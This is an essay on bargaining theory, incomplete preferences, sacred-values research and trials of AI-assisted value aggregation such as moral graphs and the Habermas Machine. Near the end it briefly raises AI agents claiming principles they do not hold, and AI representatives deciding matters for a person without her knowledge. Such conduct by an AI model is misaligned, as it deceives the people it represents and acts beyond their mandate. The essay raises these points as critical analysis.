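Arrow asks a councillor for one of the 13 possible orderings of the three options, while Nash asks her to rank every lottery over them as well. Nash first assumes that anyone offered two prospects, including uncertain ones, can decide which is preferable or that they are equally desirable. If she ranks the reservoir first, the burial ground second and the farmland last, she must also say what chance of getting the reservoir, and otherwise the farmland, would be exactly as good as getting the burial ground for certain. That chance is her utility for the burial ground on a scale where the farmland scores 0 and the reservoir scores 1.

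The number can change the deal completely. Suppose she is bargaining with a colleague who scores the burial ground at 1, the reservoir at 0.2 and the farmland at 0. Nash's theory allows them to agree to settle the matter by lottery.

| Her score for the burial ground | Chance of the reservoir under the Nash solution |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 0% |

She loses more often when she minds losing less, even though her ordering is the same in every row. A rule that used only orderings would treat the three cases alike.

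If she cannot say whether the burial ground is better than a 50% chance of the reservoir, Nash's first assumption fails. *A New (Simplified) Derivation of Nash's Bargaining Solution* (Nguyen, Bokati and Kreinovich, 2020) does not require a complete preference relation between the alternatives. This does not help her, because the rule still multiplies the parties' utilities and she has no single utility to put into it.

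### Dividing the land when one party's values are unresolved

Suppose the council lets a water company and the families of the dead divide the valley's land. The land amounts to one unit, and neither side gets any if they fail to agree. The company values its share x at x. The families get 1 − x, but they haven't resolved how much each part matters. If every hectare matters equally, their utility is 1 − x. If the first hectares around the graves matter most, it might be √(1 − x). Both valuations seem acceptable to them.

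With the first valuation, the Nash solution maximises x(1 − x), so the company gets half the land. With the second, it maximises x√(1 − x), so the company gets two thirds. If the families also accept the valuations in between, the company's share could be anywhere from half to two thirds, and the theory gives no way to narrow that range.

Kıbrıs applies the same formulas to a country negotiating its tariffs with the European Union, and attributes the change to attitudes to risk. Someone whose utility is √(1 − x) would give up some land to avoid gambling over it. Under the Nash solution, a party does better when its opponent is more averse to risk.

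This gives the families a reason to settle their values in a particular way before they negotiate. They get half the land if they tell the mediator that every hectare matters equally, and a third if they report the other valuation. Neither report would be a lie, since they accept both valuations. More generally, when everyone knows which way each party wants the division to go, a party bargaining under the Nash rule does best by acting as if it disliked risk as little as possible. A gap in its values gives it some room to do this honestly, unless the other side gets to fill the gap first.

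A similar range appears when people act separately instead of following a bargaining rule. Bade (2006), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, studies games in which players may be unable to rank some outcomes. An equilibrium is a set of choices that no player has reason to depart from alone. Bade shows that the equilibria of such a game are exactly the combined equilibria of a family of games with complete preferences. So the theory still works, but it may predict many outcomes where it would otherwise predict few.

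Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) proposes the best-known alternative to the Nash solution. It gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could get from any deal the other would accept, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the valley, the most either side could get is all the land. If the families value each hectare equally, both sides get half of their largest gain. With the second valuation, the fractions are equal when x = √(1 − x), so the company gets about 0.62 of the land.

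Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with the condition that a party should not lose when its opportunities improve. Suppose the best possible gains for two parties lie on straight lines from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and then to (1, 0). The Nash solution gives each party 0.75. New deals then extend the best possible gains to the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7). For any positive gain to the first party, the second can now get more than before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), which reduces the second party's gain from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party about 0.77.

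In September 2026 Peitler and Schlag compared both with a bargaining version of their own rule. This version scores each party 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at its best acceptable deal, then adds the scores.

| Rule | Company's share if the families' utility is 1 − x | Company's share if it is √(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 0.62 |
| Peitler and Schlag | Every division ties | 3/4 |

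Under all three rules, the families have to choose one column. The Kalai–Smorodinsky range is narrower here but still a range, and the families have to agree on a rule before they can tell which range they face.

### Deals that need only clear improvements

People made bargains long before anyone measured utility. In Nash's example, Bill can accept the trade if he knows he would rather have the pen, toy and knife than the four things he gives up. He doesn't need to know by how much, or whether he would swap the pen for the box he kept.

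Councillors can do the same by adding other decisions to the package. Suppose an engineer proposes a lower dam that leaves the graves dry, and the council adds a protected path to the burial ground and free irrigation for the farms downstream. Councillor 1 gets some water, Councillor 2 gets the graves protected, and Councillor 3 gets more food grown in the region, although the valley loses some fields. If each finds the package better than keeping the farmland, they can adopt it. None of them has to compare the original reservoir with the burial ground, so they can agree even if those two cannot be ranked.

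They don't need to share a reason either, just as supporters of gender quotas don't. In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term *incompletely theorised agreements* for cases in which people accept a particular result without agreeing on the principle behind it. Such agreements give little guidance for later cases, so the same council will have to start again when it decides about a second valley with graves and no farms.

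Mediators can look for such deals without asking for complete rankings. *Mediation with incomplete information* describes a method by Clímaco and Dias in which each party accepts a range of weights for the issues, and the mediator gradually relaxes those ranges to find an agreement. If a deal improves on the present situation under all the weights a party accepts, that party benefits whichever of them turn out to be right.

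A partial ranking can also show where more information would help. *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (Bonatti, Faella and Sauro, 2014) gives the example of Bob, who wants piano lessons. One teacher offers a class of five for $15 or private lessons for $35, and another offers a class of three for $20 or private lessons for $40. Bob prefers private lessons with the first teacher and the class with the second, but he can't rank those two offers until he has attended a trial lesson with each teacher. The paper also considers software agents that shop for people. An agent with a partial ranking can discard the worse offers and return the rest to its user, who may know things the agent doesn't.

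Accepting clear improvements can lead to more than one result. Everyone may prefer each of two packages to the farmland, while at least one councillor cannot rank the packages against each other. Whichever package the council adopts first, she will not agree to replace it with the other. Whoever makes the first acceptable proposal therefore has much the same advantage as the person who sets the order of votes.

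### Why gaps favour the status quo

One precaution against the money pump was to change plans only for something better. The economist Truman Bewley proposed that people with incomplete rankings follow the same rule, starting from a default option. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) calls this the inertia condition.

Suppose a councillor thinks that saving a hundred graves is worth somewhere between 1 million and 3 million cubic metres of water, and can't be more exact. If the graves are protected now, she will agree to flood a hundred of them only for more than 3 million cubic metres. If the council has already approved the dam, she will agree to a design that saves a hundred graves only if the town loses less than 1 million cubic metres. If the trade is a hundred graves for 2 million cubic metres, she refuses it in both directions. Two towns with identical councillors could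 therefore keep opposite plans for identical valleys, only because one of them had already approved a dam.

In a negotiating group, as under the unanimity rule, a gap in one person's ranking is enough to block a change. Disagreement between people with no gaps can also block it. If one councillor values a hundred graves at exactly 1 million cubic metres and another at exactly 3 million, together they would block the same trades as the councillor who can't decide. An outsider who saw only the failed negotiations couldn't tell whether the cause was a gap or a disagreement.

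A lottery would not necessarily help either. Bonatti and colleagues add an axiom that keeps a gap in someone's ranking from disappearing when the options become prizes in a lottery. If a councillor can't rank the reservoir or the burial ground against the farmland, the axiom implies that no lottery between the reservoir and the burial ground is strictly better for her than the farmland. Under Bewley's condition, she would turn down every such lottery. Nash could use lotteries to create compromises because he assumed that everyone could rank them.

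Other models of choice also include a tendency to stick with the status quo but allow more varied behaviour. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) presents one that accounts for every pattern of choice that Bewley's model can explain when the status quo has a fixed outcome, and for some that Bewley's cannot. Neither model implies that the status quo is better than the alternatives. Sometimes it is better because people have made plans around it, but a council that wants to keep the farmland for that reason can include the reason in its ranking and debate it openly.

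A councillor who cannot rank the options can abstain from a majority vote, but in a negotiation that needs her consent, her indecision counts as a refusal.

### Power and the disagreement point

So far, the company and the families would each get nothing if they failed to agree. If the company could instead buy water from a neighbouring valley, which would be worth 0.4 to it, the bargain would change. If the families value each hectare equally, the Nash solution maximises (x − 0.4)(1 − x), where x is the company's share. That share rises from 0.5 to 0.7, even though neither the land nor what the graves mean to the families has changed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same answer.

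The families do worse if the company owns the land and can threaten to plough up the graves. If the families would count that as a loss of 0.2 and the company would lose nothing, the company's share under the Nash solution rises to 0.8. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls objected that a distribution based on how well people can threaten each other is not a conception of justice. Bargaining theorists often regard the same feature as a merit. Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point*, proposes a solution under which a party with a better fallback always gets more, and calls this intuitive.

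Both views can be right, because they answer different questions. Nash asked what rational bargainers should expect to get, and a party with a good alternative can hold out for more. Rawls asked what they ought to get. A theorist can also represent unequal power, without justifying it, by giving each party's gain an exponent that reflects its strength. If neither side has a fallback and the company has three quarters of the bargaining power, it gets three quarters of the land.

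In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that, before bargaining, people must remove from the disagreement point anything they gained by making others worse off. The company would then lose the advantage of its threat to the graves but keep its access to water in the next valley, and its share would fall from 0.8 to 0.7. Gauthier then has the parties minimise the largest concession anyone makes, measured as a fraction of what that person could have gained. With two parties, this gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

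Gauthier's correction deals with the worst cases, but somebody has to decide what counts as making others worse off. The families may think the company wronged them when it bought the land, while the company may think it paid a fair price. The parties have to settle that moral dispute before they can bargain about anything else. The correction also doesn't help people who are poor through nobody's fault, who still have little to fall back on if bargaining fails.

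T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) proposes a test that doesn't depend on bargaining power. The test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, given the burdens it would place on them and the burdens that other principles would place on others. The families' objection to flooding the graves has the same force whether or not they have other options. But the council still has to judge whether their objection is stronger than that of the people who would run short of water. A councillor might manage this for one decision without a complete ranking. If she can't rank those two losses against each other, though, Scanlon's test still requires the comparison she couldn't make.

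Bargaining can avoid comparing people's losses by relying on the disagreement point instead. Contractualists who object to relying on it have to reintroduce some comparison of losses.

### Money and symbolic concessions

Bargaining theorists usually assume that adding money to an offer makes it more attractive. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this with 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. All of them opposed compromise on the issues in question. Some also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify compromise. These participants, whom Ginges and colleagues call moral absolutists, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

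Each person responded to one of three types of hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one set for settlers, the first deal had Israel giving up 99% of the West Bank, absorbing no refugees and living beside a Palestinian state. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third included no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

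The added incentives reduced opposition among people who weren't absolutists, but increased anger and support for violence among absolutists, whether the incentive was money or a promise of a life free from war or terrorism. Compared with the plain deal, symbolic concessions roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three quarters.

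The symbolic concessions didn't make people noticeably more confident that the deals would succeed, so the concessions probably didn't work by making peace look more likely. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, told an interviewer in 2006 that if Israel apologised for 1948, "then we can talk about negotiating over our right of return". In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod also interviewed leaders and members of the public, and they suggest ways to reframe such disputes to make negotiation possible.

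These are good experiments, with large samples of people who had something at stake. But they measured anger and support for violence, and someone who is less angry about a deal may still reject it. The deals were also imaginary, and there is less evidence from experiments with real money. In *The price of your soul*, researchers let people name a price, up to $100, for signing away each of their stated choices. Most people refused to sell at least some of them, even though signing committed them to nothing. The cap may have been too low for some items, but few of the prices named were close to it.

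As with protected values, none of this is direct evidence of gaps. Bargaining theory can treat "the deal with a bribe" as a different outcome from "the deal", which allows for people who like a deal less once it comes with money. But the families' utility then depends on what an offer means to them, which a mediator can't work out from the hectares and the money alone.

Threats may backfire as well. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, surveyed 1,997 Iranians online. Of the 1,418 asked about nuclear energy, 14% said that Iran should not give it up however great the benefits. When a deal included $40 billion or a threat of further sanctions, these people approved of it less and expected more anger. The other participants were asked about nuclear weapons, and the 13% who took the same view of those showed no such effect. Perhaps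 only nuclear energy had become a sacred value, or the result for weapons may be less precise, since only 75 people held the absolute view about weapons. The difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant.

Symbolic concessions can also be harder to trade than they look. In *Topology of a Gordian Knot*, Assouline and Trager (2015) described a peace settlement to a representative sample of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. Approval of the same terms depended strongly on whether they were presented as a negotiating defeat for Israel. Both sides can exchange apologies, but they can't both win support by telling their own people that the other side lost, because each will probably hear what the other says.

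More recent surveys suggest war makes these conflicts harder to negotiate. *How Gaza Sees the 2023–2025 War* (Atran, Rodriguez-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 500 face-to-face interviews from January 2025. The more people were prepared to sacrifice for national sovereignty, the right of return or rule by sharia, the less willing they were to make peace with Israel. People who saw Israelis as more human were more willing to make sacrifices for peace. These are correlations at one moment in a war, so they don't show which attitude causes the other. Such attitudes can change over longer periods, and the paper gives the example of Germany and Japan before and after the Second World War.

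*What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) describes the most committed people as holding ideals they see as indivisible and as part of who they are. A family in the valley might feel this way about its graves. The council would then do better to begin by apologising for past neglect, or by promising that nobody will ever build on the burial ground in town, than by offering money. This might still fail, because the evidence shows only that symbolic concessions reduce anger, and the families have a veto.

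### What people consider a good compromise

The product rule also has some support among people with no stake in the outcome. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to advise an imaginary health department. They chose the "best compromise" from three proposals that affected three equally large groups. In one scenario, the proposals would save each group this much on the cost of a medical visit:

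| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding the savings favours Proposal 2 and multiplying them favours Proposal 3. Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life. When the two methods favoured different proposals, people who saw only the numbers chose the larger product 54% of the time and the larger sum 17% of the time. Those given charts chose the larger product between 67% and 76% of the time. They preferred it even when the only chart represented sums as areas.

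The figure for people without charts is less convincing than the results with charts. In scenarios where the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, people without charts picked it only 42% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%. Many of them probably found the numbers hard to follow.

Moore and colleagues don't think people multiply in their heads. In the scenario above, someone who just wanted to avoid leaving one group with almost nothing would also choose Proposal 3. But across the scenarios, people preferred the product's answer whenever it differed from that of a rule based only on the worst-off group or a sum with a penalty for inequality.

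The choice of rule matters more often in some sets of cases than in others. Sums and products disagreed in under 1% of the scenarios built from the values 1, 51 and 101, and in about 17% of those built from random numbers between 1 and 101. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing data, the two rules disagreed in 15% of cases from a collection of values that bear on everyday moral dilemmas, and in 0.7% of cases from a large survey about self-driving cars.

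The experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer products to every kind of sum. Peitler and Schlag's later rule puts each group's gains on a scale from 0 to 1 before adding them. With a saving of $1 as the disagreement point, as Moore and colleagues assume, Proposals 2 and 3 each score 2 points under that rule. To compare it with the Nash solution, researchers would need scenarios in which the two rules favor different proposals.

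The participants also had an easier task than the council because they knew exactly how much each group would gain, measured in the same unit for every group. They had no veto and nothing of their own to lose, so their answers are more useful to an arbitrator than to someone predicting what the company and the families will sign. Before an arbitrator could multiply the gains in the valley, the families would have to say how much they value leaving the graves where they are.

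## Trials of AI-assisted agreement on values

A mediator would have to interview hundreds of people to learn what the graves mean to every family in the town, and then combine their answers. Language models can now do the interviews and draft the proposals. Several research teams have tried this, and one thinks it gives large groups an alternative to voting and bargaining.

### How the moral graph works

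Klingefjord and colleagues designed a process called Moral Graph Elicitation because they think voting on values has two faults. It ignores context, since a value that suits someone in a city may not suit someone in a small town. It also ignores that people's values improve as they learn, so the most popular value is unlikely to be the wisest. They reject bargaining because the parties have to tell each other which trade-offs they would accept, which becomes impractical in a large group. They based the process on Wikipedia's example, where many people work on one shared object and end up approving of it.

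Here the shared object is a *moral graph*, a network that links people's stated values by judgements that one value is wiser than another in a given context. The team tried the process on 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

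The process has five steps:

1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the reply is a slogan, the chatbot asks about a choice the participant has made, or a person they admire, and what that person would pay attention to.
2. The chatbot turns the answers into a *values card*, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. If an existing card seems to express the same value, the participant sees that card instead.
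3. GPT-4 writes stories about people who used to act on one value and now act on another. Each participant reads three stories and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the person became wiser.
4. If a majority says yes, the graph gets a link from the old value to the new one.
5. PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, gives every value a score. Each link counts as a vote, and it counts for more if it comes from a value with a high score.

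In one story, a parent moves from instilling discipline to encouraging curiosity, after realising that both are ways to give the child a sense of achievement and that curiosity does this better. Participants agreed that this made the parent wiser. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because each matters in its own way. The graph can therefore leave some pairs of values unranked.

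### What the participants agreed to

Almost everyone (97%) ended up with a card, and the median participant finished in 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links. It contained one small cycle, which the researchers ignored when they calculated the scores. They also left out conflicts they could not resolve, which happened about 4% of the time.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, describes cases in which a Republican and a Democrat supported different values but agreed that a third value was wiser.

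The trial's best-known result is that 89% of participants thought something was fair, but accounts differ on what that was.

| Where the figure appears | What 89% agreed with |
|---|---|
| Abstract of the 2024 paper | The final moral graph was fair, even if their own value did not win |
| Main text of the same paper | Their own value ended up in a fair position |
| Appendix to the same paper | The winning value belonged ahead of their own |
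| Edelman and colleagues | Both the process and the output were fair |

According to the main text, participants saw their own card beside two neighbouring cards, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. They judged its position among only these three cards, out of 85 in the graph. Someone could find a middle position fair without thinking that the card above was wiser. The figure is good evidence that few people felt their contribution had been misplaced, but broader versions of the claim go beyond what the researchers asked.

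Participants in the trial also had not used a model trained on the graph, as the Meaning Alignment Institute points out. The institute expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

For comparison, the team ran two studies of 300 people each on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on short statements written by other users. One study asked for general rules for a chatbot, and the other used the abortion question. The moral graph process did better on every relevant survey question, including whether people trusted the process. But the Pol.is users could only write short statements and vote on them, while a chatbot had interviewed the moral graph participants about their own lives. In the abortion study, the starting statements were also the raw first answers from the moral graph trial, which the interviews were designed to get beyond. The advantage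 may therefore come mostly from the interview rather than the graph. A study could help separate the two by interviewing everyone, then having half vote on the cards and half judge the stories.

### What the cards leave out

Klingefjord and colleagues published the interview with the participant whose first answer they rated the most ideological. She began by saying that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The chatbot eventually offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs.

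She accepted this only for Christians, because she thought it wrong to encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users, then asked again. She answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The card omits this condition, even though the graph was meant to find values for a model that everyone would use. The interview therefore removed the most disputed part of her view before anyone else could judge it.

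This is only one interview, but it shows how a process can find agreement by changing what people are agreeing to. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed several teams that OpenAI had funded, including this one, for *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. They raise the related worry that as values become universal enough for everyone to share, they may become less useful for deciding what to do. Republicans and Democrats might both agree that the wisdom of elders is important, but it is unclear how a chatbot should act on that.

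One of the trial's results fits this worry. When participants chose which values were wise to apply to their question, they selected cards written for that question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the cards carry over well to new situations. But we would see the same result if the cards were too general to distinguish a question about abortion from one about homework.

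The cards could still help the three councillors who all say the decision is about respect for the dead but mean different things by it. Their cards would show the difference, which the council might otherwise notice only when the votes came in. The council would then have to judge which kind of respect was wiser.

### The votes inside the graph

Participants in the trial made that judgement by voting on whether someone in a story had become wiser. This question is more informative than asking which value they liked best. But a majority still decided each link, so the links can form a cycle. This would happen if the three councillors ranked three kinds of respect in the same pattern as they ranked the three uses of the valley.

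Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles when a question is really about who wins and who loses, and they say their process cannot resolve these cycles. They suggest giving different groups different models, or using another method, "like voting".

The trial found only one cycle, but there are reasons to expect few whatever people think. A cycle of three values can appear only if all three pairs have links, and most pairs had none. There were only 100 links, while the 85 values would form more than 1,100 pairs within the three questions even if they were divided evenly among them. GPT-4 also chose which values to compare, looking for pairs in which one value might plausibly improve on the other. And according to the Meaning Alignment Institute, the process did not add links that would have created loops.

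Each link also rested on few votes. If all 500 people judged three stories, they gave 1,500 answers, or at most 15 per link on average. The institute says it used a stricter test than a simple majority and rejected a link if a substantial minority thought it should go the other way or if the answers were too scattered. Of 71 possible links with enough votes to consider, only two failed because people disagreed about the direction. This suggests that participants agreed about the pairs they saw, although GPT-4 had a large part in producing that agreement.

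GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants who said yes may have been judging the writing. The researchers acknowledge this risk and say that more work is needed to measure it. A simple check would be to write equally persuasive stories in both directions for the same pair of values and show them to different people. If most readers of each story thought the parent had become wiser, whether the parent moved from discipline to curiosity or from curiosity to discipline, the link would reflect GPT-4's skill as a storyteller.

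The scores also depend on judgements of wisdom being transitive. If people judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and some third value wiser than curiosity, PageRank treats the first judgement as indirect support for the third value. The researchers say that this kind of transitivity seems to hold for at least one step, based on the survey in which people judged the position of their own card. However, respondents in that survey did not compare the first and last values in a chain, as a test of transitivity would require.

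### How PageRank fills the gaps

Suppose the council uses this process to decide what should guide its treatment of the graves. One card is about following the burial regulations ("rules"), another about asking the families what they need ("families"), and a third about keeping the dead as part of the town's life ("memory"). Majorities judge "families" wiser than "rules", and "memory" wiser than "families".

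With the usual setting of 0.85, known as the damping factor, PageRank gives a value v the score

score(v) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × (the total of score(u)/links(u) for every value u that links to v),

where N is the number of values and links(u) is the number of links leading out of u. No link leads out of memory, so PageRank treats it as linking equally to every value. The scores are 0.18 for rules, 0.34 for families and 0.47 for memory, which is the order we would expect.

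Now someone submits a card about providing water as cheaply as possible ("thrift"), and nobody compares it with the others.

| | Rules | Families | Memory | Thrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three values | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 | – |
| Thrift added, with no links | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Two more values added, both judged less wise than thrift | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

In the second row, thrift ties with rules, so PageRank has turned a missing comparison into a tie. In the third row, thrift comes first, although nobody has judged it against memory, families or rules. A councillor who wanted thrift to win could therefore submit two weak versions of it and wait for her colleagues to agree that thrift was wiser than either. The program that merges similar cards would remove exact copies, but it is supposed to keep cards that express different values.

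PageRank can contradict the links by ranking a value above one that people judged wiser. Suppose people judge three values less wise than families, and judge families less wise than both memory and a new value, "ceremony". Families scores 0.31, while memory and ceremony score 0.22 each, because PageRank splits the support from families between them. Families would win even if every participant had said that memory was wiser, so PageRank fails something very close to the unanimity condition.

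These graphs are invented and don't show that PageRank distorted the trial's results, but they affect how we read one of its findings. "Informed Autonomy" was the value that came up most often in 60 interviews with people who had considered or had an abortion. As more people took part in the trial, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers see this as a sign that the graph brings expertise to the top. They may be right, but this is one value from one question, and a value can also rise because people have submitted many weaker alternatives to it.

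The council could avoid these problems by ignoring the scores and keeping the graph's maximal options, which are the values with no link to a wiser one. In the last example, these are memory and ceremony. Keeping both doesn't require the council to rank values that the graph leaves unranked. A chatbot can work with several values at once, and Klingefjord and colleagues are content to leave it some discretion where the graph gives no recommendation. But the council has only one valley, so it still has to choose if memory favours the burial ground and ceremony favours moving the graves.

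### An election with predicted votes

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, openly uses voting. It writes statements that people with different opinions might all endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that its 5,734 participants preferred these statements to ones by human mediators, and that their views often converged afterwards. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI's statements at just over 56%.

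Participants in groups of up to five first write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts group statements, another predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes the system as repeating this with 16 drafts at a time until it has four winners. The participants then rank those four themselves, and the same voting rule chooses one. Finally, they criticise the chosen statement, and the system uses their comments to produce a revised one.

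The voting rule is the Schulze method, which starts with a majority vote on every pair of drafts. If the results form a cycle, it compares chains of majorities, treating each chain as only as strong as its narrowest majority. In the cycle among the three councillors, every majority is two to one, so all three options tie. When some majorities are larger than others, the method can usually find a winner, but Arrow's theorem still applies. The method violates the independence condition, so adding a losing draft can change which of the other drafts wins.

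Members of the team behind the most successful trial of AI mediation describe their system as a "simulated election". *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the team tested the system's parts separately, the combination of predicted rankings and vote counting contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. An earlier version added up predicted scores, but that required comparing the strength of different people's preferences and might have rewarded exaggeration.

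The model also scores each draft for each person and ranks the drafts by score, so even a participant who could not choose between two drafts gets a complete ranking. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct the predictions, and using a range of possible rankings when the predictions are uncertain. That would be an improvement, and a range of rankings resembles the set of admissible orderings on the vagueness view. But a prediction may be uncertain because someone expressed a firm opinion badly, or have high confidence when the person is torn.

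A group can also endorse a statement without settling anything. All three councillors might support "The town should honour its dead and secure its water supply", which doesn't say whether to build the dam. Tessler and colleagues found that statements written for small groups were informative, but warned that trying to please a much larger group could produce short, bland ones.

For larger groups, the team proposes working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, the tables would form ten clusters, and the system would look for common ground at each level. This would make the process easier to check, but the result could depend on how residents are grouped. If each stage followed a majority, a position could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000 residents. A system that looks for compromises should do better,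 but the team has not yet tested the idea.

Whoever trains the drafting model also has some of a committee chair's power to set the agenda, because participants can only rank the statements they see. The number of possible statements is practically infinite, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* examines whether a sample of 16 is enough to represent them.

Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recounts Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine that optimises for it may conflict with the kind of discussion he had in mind. The participants also never talk to each other. This protects them from social pressure and dominant first speakers, but they lose the chance to build trust, which the council may need if it has to carry out an unpopular plan.

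*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. A representative would have to respond to proposals that the person it represents had never seen. If she could not have ranked those proposals, the representative would be deciding something her values leave open, without her knowledge.

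### Averaging what people mean

A more direct approach is to represent each person's values mathematically and combine them. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, describe a value as a rule that scores each action in a given context from −1 to 1. A person's *value system* is a set of values ranked by importance. They argue that ordinary methods of combining preferences are not enough, because people can differ about what a value means as well as how much it matters. They count only one published method for combining value systems, which is not the moral graph.

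That method looks for the value system closest to everyone's, with a setting p that determines what "closest" means. At p = 1, it minimises the total distance from all members. As p increases, the members furthest away count for more, until only the largest distance matters.

Suppose the councillors score how well flooding the valley respects the dead. Councillor 1, who wants to move the graves with a proper ceremony, gives it 0.8. The other two give it −0.6 and −0.7. With p = 1, the group's score is −0.6, however strongly Councillor 1 disagrees. If only the largest distance matters, the score is 0.05, which means flooding the graves is roughly neutral, a view none of the councillors holds.

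When people hold opposite views of what a value means, Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend reconciling those views before combining them, or splitting the value in two. "Security", for example, could become "personal security" for people who want to own guns and "public security" for those who want to restrict them. Splitting the value makes the disagreement clearer, but people then disagree about which value is more important. The group still has to combine its members' rankings of the values, which is the kind of problem Arrow studied.

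### Teaching models to negotiate

Language models might instead learn to negotiate between values. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. They used 1,100 invented dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing roles, such as a negotiator who wants to minimise cost and one who wants to maximise quality. If another model judged that the two had agreed on a concrete plan within seven turns, the plan received a score from 0 to 5 for how well it served "Collective Agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If the negotiators failed to agree, the score was zero.

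During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%. On new dilemmas, an AI judge preferred the trained model's solutions to the original model's in 57% to 63% of its consistent verdicts, depending on how the models generated their answers. A third model, which had trained for the same goal without negotiating, won only about 40% of the time against the original. This training apparently made the model worse at settling disputes, often because it proposed plans that fitted the goal but were impractical.

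This differs a good deal from Nash bargaining, where each party has its own utility and can walk away. Here one outside judge scores the outcome, so the training already relies on a ranking of all possible plans. Every agreement scores at least as high as a failure to agree. If the families' negotiator were trained this way, it would never have a reason to refuse a bad deal, and the families would lose the protection of a veto.

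In one published example, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One negotiator wants to protect the client's confidentiality, and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposes guiding the client to confess voluntarily, and says this ensures that the innocent person goes free. The AI judge praises the proposal as realistic. It is sensible to try this first, but if the client refuses, the therapist still has to choose between the two values, and the proposal doesn't help with that choice.

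Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and that they did no human evaluation. They also did not test which part of the training caused the improvement. The high agreement rate at the start suggests that many of the dilemmas were fairly easy for the model. None of the dilemmas affected a real person's interests.

Edelman and colleagues hope that AI agents will eventually negotiate by disclosing their values and making commitments based on them. An agent committed to protecting the burial ground because the town made a promise would be easier to predict in unforeseen situations than one that only disclosed a utility score. But Edelman and colleagues list several unsolved problems, such as how to guarantee that these commitments lead to cooperation and how to stop agents from claiming principles they don't have. The families could already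 gain by choosing which of two acceptable valuations to report to a mediator. A false principle might be even harder to detect because it could come with convincing reasons.

They also ask whether the moral graph can work for larger and more diverse populations, and what formal guarantees a method for combining values could offer. A reasonable minimum would be that the method never ranks a value above one that everyone judges wiser. PageRank does not guarantee this, and adding participants would not fix it.
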